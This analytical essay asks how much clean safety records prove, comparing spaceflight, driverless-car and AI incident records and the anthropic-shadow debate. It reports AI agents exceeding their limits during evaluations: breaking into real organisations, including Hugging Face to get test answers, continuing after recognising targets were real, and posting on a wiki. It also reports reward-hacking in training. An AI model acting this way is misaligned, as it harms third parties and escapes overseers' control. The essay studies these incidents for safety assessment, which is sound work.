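Anthropic's longest-running gap was in its safety filters and involved no misbehaviour by a model. The company pays contractors to converse with its models and rate the answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a setting intended for internal use turned off the filters meant to block help with biological weapons on this traffic between May 2025 and April 2026, along with the logging of suspicious conversations. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

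Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it later had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, check every message people had sent. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers so that the developer can fix the weakness. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

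The review makes widespread misuse unlikely, but its evidence is weakest for the red-teaming transcripts, where a careful attacker would most likely have hidden. Anthropic wrote that a threat actor could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and a red-teaming role would have given them an excuse to ask dangerous questions. Staff read only 30 of the 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts. Finding no misuse in those 30 is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with misuse in up to about 35 of the 378. The review would also have missed any misuse that Sonnet 5 failed to flag.

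Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But it also concluded that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", and it revised its February risk assessment upwards because the original hadn't considered the contractor platforms. This is the right way to treat late discoveries, since each one is evidence about how many other failures remain unfound as well as about the failure itself.

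### What the delay does to recent months

If failures take time to be discovered, a recent month without known failures is weaker evidence of safety than an older one. Each month should count in proportion to the chance that a failure in it would have been found by now. If discovery always took two months, the latest three months of a clean record would count as one month, and if it always took three, they would not count at all.

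Real delays vary. Suppose the average delay is three months and an undiscovered failure is equally likely to surface on any given day. The chance that a failure has surfaced within t months is then 1 − e^(−t/3). Averaging this chance over each month gives the latest month a weight of 15%, the one before it 39%, and the one before that 56%. Together, the three months count as about 1.1 months of complete records.

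Late discovery can greatly reduce the likelihood ratio. Suppose one person thinks a company's models never break into outside systems, and another thinks they do so once a month on average. If people discovered every break-in at once, the second person should expect a quarter to look clean when it ends only 5% of the time, and a clean quarter would favour the first person's view by 20 to 1. With the varying delays above, the chance rises to 33% and the ratio falls to 3 to 1. If discovery always takes three months, the ratio is 1 to 1, so a clean quarter favours neither view.

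This problem is worst for new models. With the same varying delays, the record of a model in use for six weeks provides about ten days' worth of evidence. Yet people most need a record for the newest models, because those are usually the most capable.

Late discovery hardly weakens the observation that AI has not caused mass death, because people would notice that immediately. It does weaken the argument that AI must be safe because smaller failures would have come first and nobody has seen any. In early July 2026, people could still have made that argument in good faith, although Anthropic's and Google's models had already broken into several organisations.

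Delays in finding incidents can also make things seem to be improving when they are not. Forlini reports that by 16 October, OpenAI's public list of such incidents had 19 entries, most of them from May or June. The problem may really have peaked then, because OpenAI has since blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation. But a list like this would tend to look the same even if nothing had improved, because there had been less time to find incidents from August and September.

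The newest incident on the list happened on 6 October and was listed within ten days. This is weak evidence that OpenAI now finds problems faster, because October incidents that take longer to find could not be on the list by mid-October. Discovery may have sped up, since OpenAI has extended its monitoring to all its evaluation traffic and all its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Only a count made several months later can show whether it has.

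### From discovery to disclosure

People outside the companies learn of incidents later still. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August but told the Australian agency on 10 September, at least 29 days later and 84 days after the break-in. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the wait to "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI sent the notice to a public mailbox for security tips, which staff checked once a day, and the prime minister's office heard nine days later.

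Incidents that affect outsiders more may take longer to become public. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, along with six reports, none of which covered the Medicare breach. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* explains that cases affecting third parties go on a "Slow Track", partly for security reasons. The delay can protect a victim that has not yet fixed its systems, but it also means that the newest public reports will tend to cover milder incidents.

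Companies also decide whether to publish at all. Google confirmed the Gemini break-ins after a newspaper report and said it had not needed to announce them because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). OpenAI did not disclose that its agents had been posting on a dormant German wiki for software developers until outside researchers found roughly 17,000 of the posts, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes a statement in which OpenAI said it had treated misalignment "largely as a research question" to cover in research publications.

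Legal deadlines do little to speed up the discovery of incidents. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that a European code gives AI providers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report other serious harm. These periods begin only when the provider becomes aware of the incident, so a provider that does not look for incidents may never face a deadline. The reports go to regulators, not to the public.

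### Near misses or successful tests?

Some people take these incidents as a reason for more confidence, because companies found the weaknesses while the harm was small. In TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, a manager at the security firm Forescout points out that the agents broke out during controlled evaluations, not in a criminal campaign, so the organisations involved could repair their defences before criminals learned to use similar techniques.

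The test conditions were also unusual. To measure everything the models could do, the companies had removed the safeguards that protect their public products. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in such tests could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. Anthropic considers its three cases closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because it had told the models that everything they could reach was a simulation. Anthropic's newest model stopped once it identified its target as real, and Google says Gemini stopped in all three of Google's cases.

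Others see the incidents as near misses that should lower confidence. OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot". Its agents had gained the equivalent of administrator control over part of Hugging Face's systems, and the harm was limited largely because the agents were only trying to get the answers to a test. Globaia's *Real-world incident record* quotes Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, who felt that the incident was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She noted that these agents had made little effort to hide, and she doubted that the next warning would be as clear.

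The cause may also persist beyond these particular tests. Computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, quoted by Forlini, argues that automated graders rewarded successful cheating during training, which makes a model more likely to cheat again. OpenAI's own review found that cheating increased over the training runs that led to the Hugging Face incident. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, counts 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That count is a claim by one party to the lawsuit, and it is unclear how the 80 relate to the 19 incidents OpenAI listed a month earlier.

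The evidence supports the optimistic reading most on the size of the harm and least on the claim that tests caught the problem. The tests measured how well models could hack and were not designed to find out whether a model would leave the exercise. Hugging Face itself detected the July attack, and models in Anthropic's tests had been breaching real organisations for about three months before anyone read the results closely enough to notice.

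The safeguards argument is sounder, because OpenAI ran its production review system on some of the July activity and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. But safeguards protect people only where they are running, and Anthropic's contractor traffic went eleven months without filters that the company believed were in place. The evidence that newer models stop themselves is thin. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled cases, and in all four runs that attacked the same company, Opus 4.7 recognised that the system was real and kept going.

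Cotra's estimate is also hard to evaluate because there is no agreed scale for how close an incident came to an AI takeover. Getting test answers is a much narrower aim than seizing power, and agents that wrote down their plans left investigators plenty of evidence. But the pessimistic reading does not depend on her estimate. The incidents show that models sometimes exceed their limits and that developers can take months to notice. Developers that had assumed otherwise should be less confident in their records, even if the incidents did little damage.

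## What makes a record count as evidence

The answers to eight questions, listed below for the six main cases, explain most of the difference between a strong safety record and a weak one.

| Question | Shuttle seals, to January 1986 | Shuttle foam, to January 2003 | Orion's heat shield | Falcon 9 | Waymo | Chatbots and agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many occasions of exposure? | 24 flights | 112 flights, with six known ramp losses | Two returns from the Moon | About 700 launches | 271 million miles | 48 months |
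| Same system throughout? | No: new putty and leak check | No: foam changed | Same kind of blocks, new path | Several versions | Frequent software updates | New models every few months |
| Dangerous conditions included? | Nothing colder than 53°F | No known hit like Columbia's | Yes | Mostly | City streets, little snow | Unknown, probably rare |
| Able to cause the harm? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably not before 2026 |
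| Failure noticed, and how soon? | Ring damage after landing | Some lost foam years later | After splashdown | Lost payloads at once | Soon, through crash reports | Mass death at once, break-ins up to months later |
| Anomalies counted against safety? | No | No | Yes | Usually | Yes, but near misses fall outside the crash rate | Sometimes |
| Comparator? | Older rockets, which management rejected | None | The first shield | Other rockets | Human drivers on the same streets | None |
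| Cause of anomalies understood? | No | No | Largely | Mostly | Partly | Partly |

A clean record limits the risk only through the occasions on which the system could have failed in the relevant way and somebody would have noticed. Let n be the number of occasions with the same system and d the share of them that included the dangerous conditions. Let a be the share on which the system was able to cause the harm, and v the chance that someone would have noticed a failure by now. If these factors vary independently, the effective exposure is

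n × d × a × v,

and the rule of three gives an upper limit on the risk of about 3 divided by that number. If any factor is zero, the record sets no limit, however large n is. No shuttle had flown with its joints near 31°F before Challenger, so d was zero for a launch at that temperature. For AI, ten months in which the models had perhaps a 10% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe come to one month of effective exposure.

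### Where the cases differ most

Falcon 9's record is stronger than the shuttle's partly because it is longer. But more shuttle flights in mild weather would not have settled whether it was safe to launch Challenger in the cold, which NASA had to decide the night before. If the shuttle had made 300 such flights without a loss, the rule of three would have put its risk of loss in mild weather below about 1% per flight. The risk at 31°F would still have depended on how cold affected the rubber O-rings in its boosters.

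The shuttle also had many more warnings per flight than Falcon 9. O-ring damage appeared on 14 of the 23 inspected shuttle flights, while Falcon 9 had three upper-stage faults in about 240 launches. NASA still learned less from its warnings than SpaceX did, because it kept redefining the damage as normal.

Waymo's cars and AI chatbots are both used on a huge scale, but Waymo can divide its crashes by its miles and compare that rate with human drivers' rate. Researchers could build a similar record for the everyday harms of chatbots if they knew how many conversations took place, if companies had to report serious injuries, and if they could compare users with similar people who don't use chatbots. They couldn't do the same for catastrophes, because none have happened.

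Waymo has a milder version of this problem with deaths, so it uses injuries, which are more common, as a guide. American roads have about 70 reported injuries for every death, so the link between the two can at least be measured. For AI, the nearest equivalent of an injury is an agent that breaks through its limits. Anthropic's six break-ins in 141,006 test runs give a rate for one kind of test, but nobody knows how many such break-ins to expect for each catastrophe.

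NASA had explanations for the damage to the booster seals and to Orion's heat shield. On flight 51-B, a seal ring burned more deeply than the engineers' calculation allowed, which contradicted the explanation for the seals, but NASA kept flying. The explanation for Orion's shield implied that the new re-entry path would do less damage, and it did. If the shield on Artemis II had lost char in about as many places as the one on Artemis I, the explanation would have been in serious doubt. Because the explanation passed that test, engineers have some basis for predicting what the shield will do on a path it has not yet flown.

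### Disasters that leave no witnesses

These comparisons assume that someone would survive to record a failure. People looking back over their own history will never find a disaster that killed everyone, whether such disasters are common or rare.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this makes people underestimate the risk. "Anthropic" here refers to the conditions that observers need in order to exist, and has nothing to do with the AI company. Their simplest model has one possible catastrophe in some past period. P is the probability that it happens, and Q is the probability that humanity survives if it does. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it happened, given that people are alive now, is

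PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

Dividing P by this gives a measure of how far the survivors' history understates the danger, which Ćirković and his co-authors call the overconfidence parameter:

η = (1 − P + PQ) / Q.

Suppose a giant volcano has an even chance of erupting in a given million years, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. Out of 100 planets like Earth, 50 would have no eruption, and people would survive the eruption on five of the other 50. Only five of the 55 planets that still had people, or 1 in 11, would have had an eruption. The true chance was 1 in 2, 5.5 times as high.

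As Q approaches zero, the factor grows without limit. For events certain to end humanity, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates". They apply the argument mainly to natural hazards whose frequency scientists estimate from traces on Earth, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes.

Evidence from elsewhere can avoid the bias. Astronomers can study nearby stars to estimate the chance that a passing star will pull Earth away from the Sun, without relying on the fact that this has not happened yet. Ćirković and his co-authors criticise a well-known argument for the safety of particle colliders because it is subject to the bias. The physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees had pointed out that for about 4.5 billion years cosmic rays have struck Earth and the Moon at higher energies than any collider can reach, without destroying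 either. But if such collisions could destroy a planet, only people on surviving planets would be there to make the argument.

### The case against the shadow

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. Someone who knew that the chance of an eruption was 1 in 2 should expect to find eruptions in only about 1 in 11 past periods. But people estimating a risk do not know the chance and have to infer it from the history. That history includes their own survival, which is much more likely if eruptions are rare.

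The two effects cancel exactly, as a small calculation shows. Suppose people have survived 22 periods that included two eruptions, and had a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. We can compare a true eruption rate of 1 in 2 per period with one of 1 in 11.

- Given that people survived, finding two eruptions favours the higher rate by about 15 to 1.
- Surviving all 22 periods favours the lower rate by about 79,000 to 1.
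- Together, the evidence favours the lower rate by about 5,200 to 1, exactly as if people had simply counted eruptions and ignored the danger of extinction.

Thomas thinks the argument for the shadow uses only the first of these facts. He calls this a form of base-rate neglect, the mistake of ignoring how probable something was before the latest evidence.

Thomas's main thought experiment adds a Martian, Jill, who watches Earth from a planet that faces no danger. Unlike Jack, who lives on Earth, Jill could have seen Earth's people die out, but both know the same history and the same facts about volcanoes. Jill can clearly treat Earth's long survival as evidence that eruptions are rare. Thomas argues that Jack has no relevant evidence that she lacks, so he should reach the same estimate.

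*Against Anthropic Shadow* (Crisford, 2022) makes a similar case with two guns. One fires 999 times out of 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. A player picks one at random and pulls the trigger in each of two rounds. A player who plans to keep the same gun has about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while one who plans to switch after the first has about 1 in 1,000. The odds differ because surviving the first round is evidence that the player picked the safer gun.

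Jessica Taylor applies the same reasoning to the Cold War in *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* (Taylor, 2023). Suppose the Cold War had either a 99% or a 10% chance of ending in extinction, with both equally likely at the start. Survivors should favour the lower risk by 90 to 1, which leaves a 1.1% chance that the risk was 99%. Taylor gets the same odds from two standard theories of how to reason about one's own existence. Under the self-sampling assumption, people treat themselves as randomly chosen from the observers in their universe. The self-indication assumption also gives more weight to universes with more observers.

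The dispute is not completely settled. Rose (2024), a forum post also called *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, started a discussion of Thomas's paper in which Lukas Finnveden considered a universe with two inhabited planets. The risk of extinction on each was either 50% or 10%, with equal starting odds. After surviving one period, people should put the probability that the risk is 50% at 35.7% on the self-indication assumption and 38.5% on the self-sampling assumption. The difference is small, whereas a full anthropic shadow would leave the probability at 50%.

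Another participant, Will Howard, objected that people who survive a dangerous game would systematically make bad bets about the next round. He withdrew the objection after simulating the game and finding that ordinary updating gave the best strategy.

Crisford found that he could recover the full anthropic shadow only with the extra assumptions that there are a very large number of inhabited planets and that people must compare themselves only with observers at the same point in their own planet's history. Nobody has clearly defined "the same point" outside simple models. How to choose this comparison group, called the reference class, also remains open in other debates. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) notes that different choices can lead to very different conclusions about how common life is in the universe.

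Thomas also relies on the premise that people who know the chance of an event should use that chance directly, without first asking how many people would exist if it happened. He expects some readers to dispute this.

### How much the shadow matters here

The choice between the two views affects some estimates less than the argument suggests. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) set an upper limit on the rate of cosmic disasters without relying on Earth's survival. They reasoned that if such disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before disaster struck. Earth formed late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, so the disasters must be rare. As Thomas reports it, their method shows with 95% confidence that disasters are at least 2.5 billion years apart on average. Thomas instead uses the 13.7 billion years that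 have passed without such a disaster, which gives a minimum of about 4.5 billion years. This is the rule of three again, since 13.7 divided by 3 is 4.6.

The gap can be much wider for humanity's own history. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates the natural extinction risk to our species from how long it has existed. According to Thomas, 200,000 years of survival is a million times more likely if the annual risk is 1 in 100 million than if it is about 1 in 14,000. But Snyder-Beattie et al. consider a correction for selection that could remove all of that evidence if humans needed the whole 200,000 years to become able to study their past.

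The question does not arise for the spaceflight and taxi records. NASA's engineers were in Jill's position because they would have been there to count a lost shuttle, as they did in 1986. People would also be there to count a failed SpaceX launch or a Waymo crash.

Most of the catastrophes people fear from AI would also leave witnesses. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe over some period was 5%, and humanity would survive nine such catastrophes out of ten. Even on the formula from Ćirković and his co-authors, survivors would have a 4.5% chance of finding one in their past, instead of 5%. This selection effect is a much smaller problem than the models' lack of ability, which means that at most a few months of the four years count as exposure.

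If the catastrophe would certainly kill everyone, people who accept the anthropic shadow would give the clean record no weight. On Thomas's view the record is ordinary evidence, but there is very little of it. If ten months count, with a 10% chance that AI was able to cause the catastrophe, someone who started out 50% confident in safety would end up 51% confident on Thomas's view and stay at 50% on the other.

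A comment on *Anthropically blind*, another post against the anthropic shadow, describes a limit on what survival can show, and this limit matters for AI. Suppose a game kills the player only if two coins both come up 1, and each coin is equally likely to be fair or stuck at 0. A player who survives ten rounds without seeing the coins can be 98% sure that they are not both fair, but the chance that a particular coin is fair has fallen only from 50% to 35%. The post's writer replied that this has nothing to do with death, since the reasoning would be the same if the coins awarded a diamond. For AI, the two coins could be the ability to cause a catastrophe and a reason to use it. A clean record is evidence that the two have not occurred together, and much weaker evidence that either is absent.

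### Adding tests and knowledge of the cause

An assessor can combine a record with other evidence by multiplying together their likelihood ratios, provided the pieces are independent, given the hypothesis.

Suppose that, on the night before Challenger's launch, an assessor is choosing between two hypotheses about the booster seals. If cold makes no difference, the risk is 1% on every flight, which was the working engineers' estimate. If cold is dangerous, the risk was 2% on earlier flights and is 13% at 31°F, in line with the later analysis by Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley. The assessor initially thinks there is only a 10% chance that cold is dangerous.

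| Evidence | Chance of it if cold is dangerous | Chance of it if cold makes no difference | Ratio | Belief that cold is dangerous afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 flights without a loss | 62% | 79% | 0.78 | 8% |
| Field-joint damage on all four cold flights and few warm ones | 50% | 2.5% | 20 | 64% |
| A ring that lost contact at 50°F in the laboratory for at least ten minutes | 90% | 30% | 3 | 84% |

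The chances in the first row follow from the two hypotheses, but the others are partly judgements. The 2.5% for the cold-weather damage is well above the 0.4% expected from luck alone because the temperature cutoff was chosen after the fact. The laboratory ratio is only 3 because squeezing a ring between metal plates may not imitate a real joint well.

Based on the flight record alone, the assessor estimates a risk of about 2% at 31°F. With all three pieces of evidence, the estimate rises to about 11%. If the last two ratios were half as large, the assessor would be 57% sure that cold was dangerous and would still estimate the risk at about 8%. An assessor who distrusted the starting belief could use conservative Bayesian inference, as researchers have done for driverless cars.

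Multiplying is reasonable here because the damage was observed on flights, while the rubber was tested in a laboratory at temperatures engineers chose. Multiplying would be riskier for an AI model's record and its test results, because a model with hidden aims could make both misleading.

Knowing the cause also helps determine which cases belong in the record. Once engineers knew that cold rubber springs back too slowly to follow the metal as a joint opens, they had reason to stop treating a flight at 75°F as a fair test of a launch at 31°F. Under the two hypotheses in the table, NASA would have needed about 400 more safe flights to offset the evidence from the damage pattern and the laboratory test. But if all those flights had been in warm weather, they might have shown only that the warm-weather risk was below 2%, while the danger in the cold remained the same.
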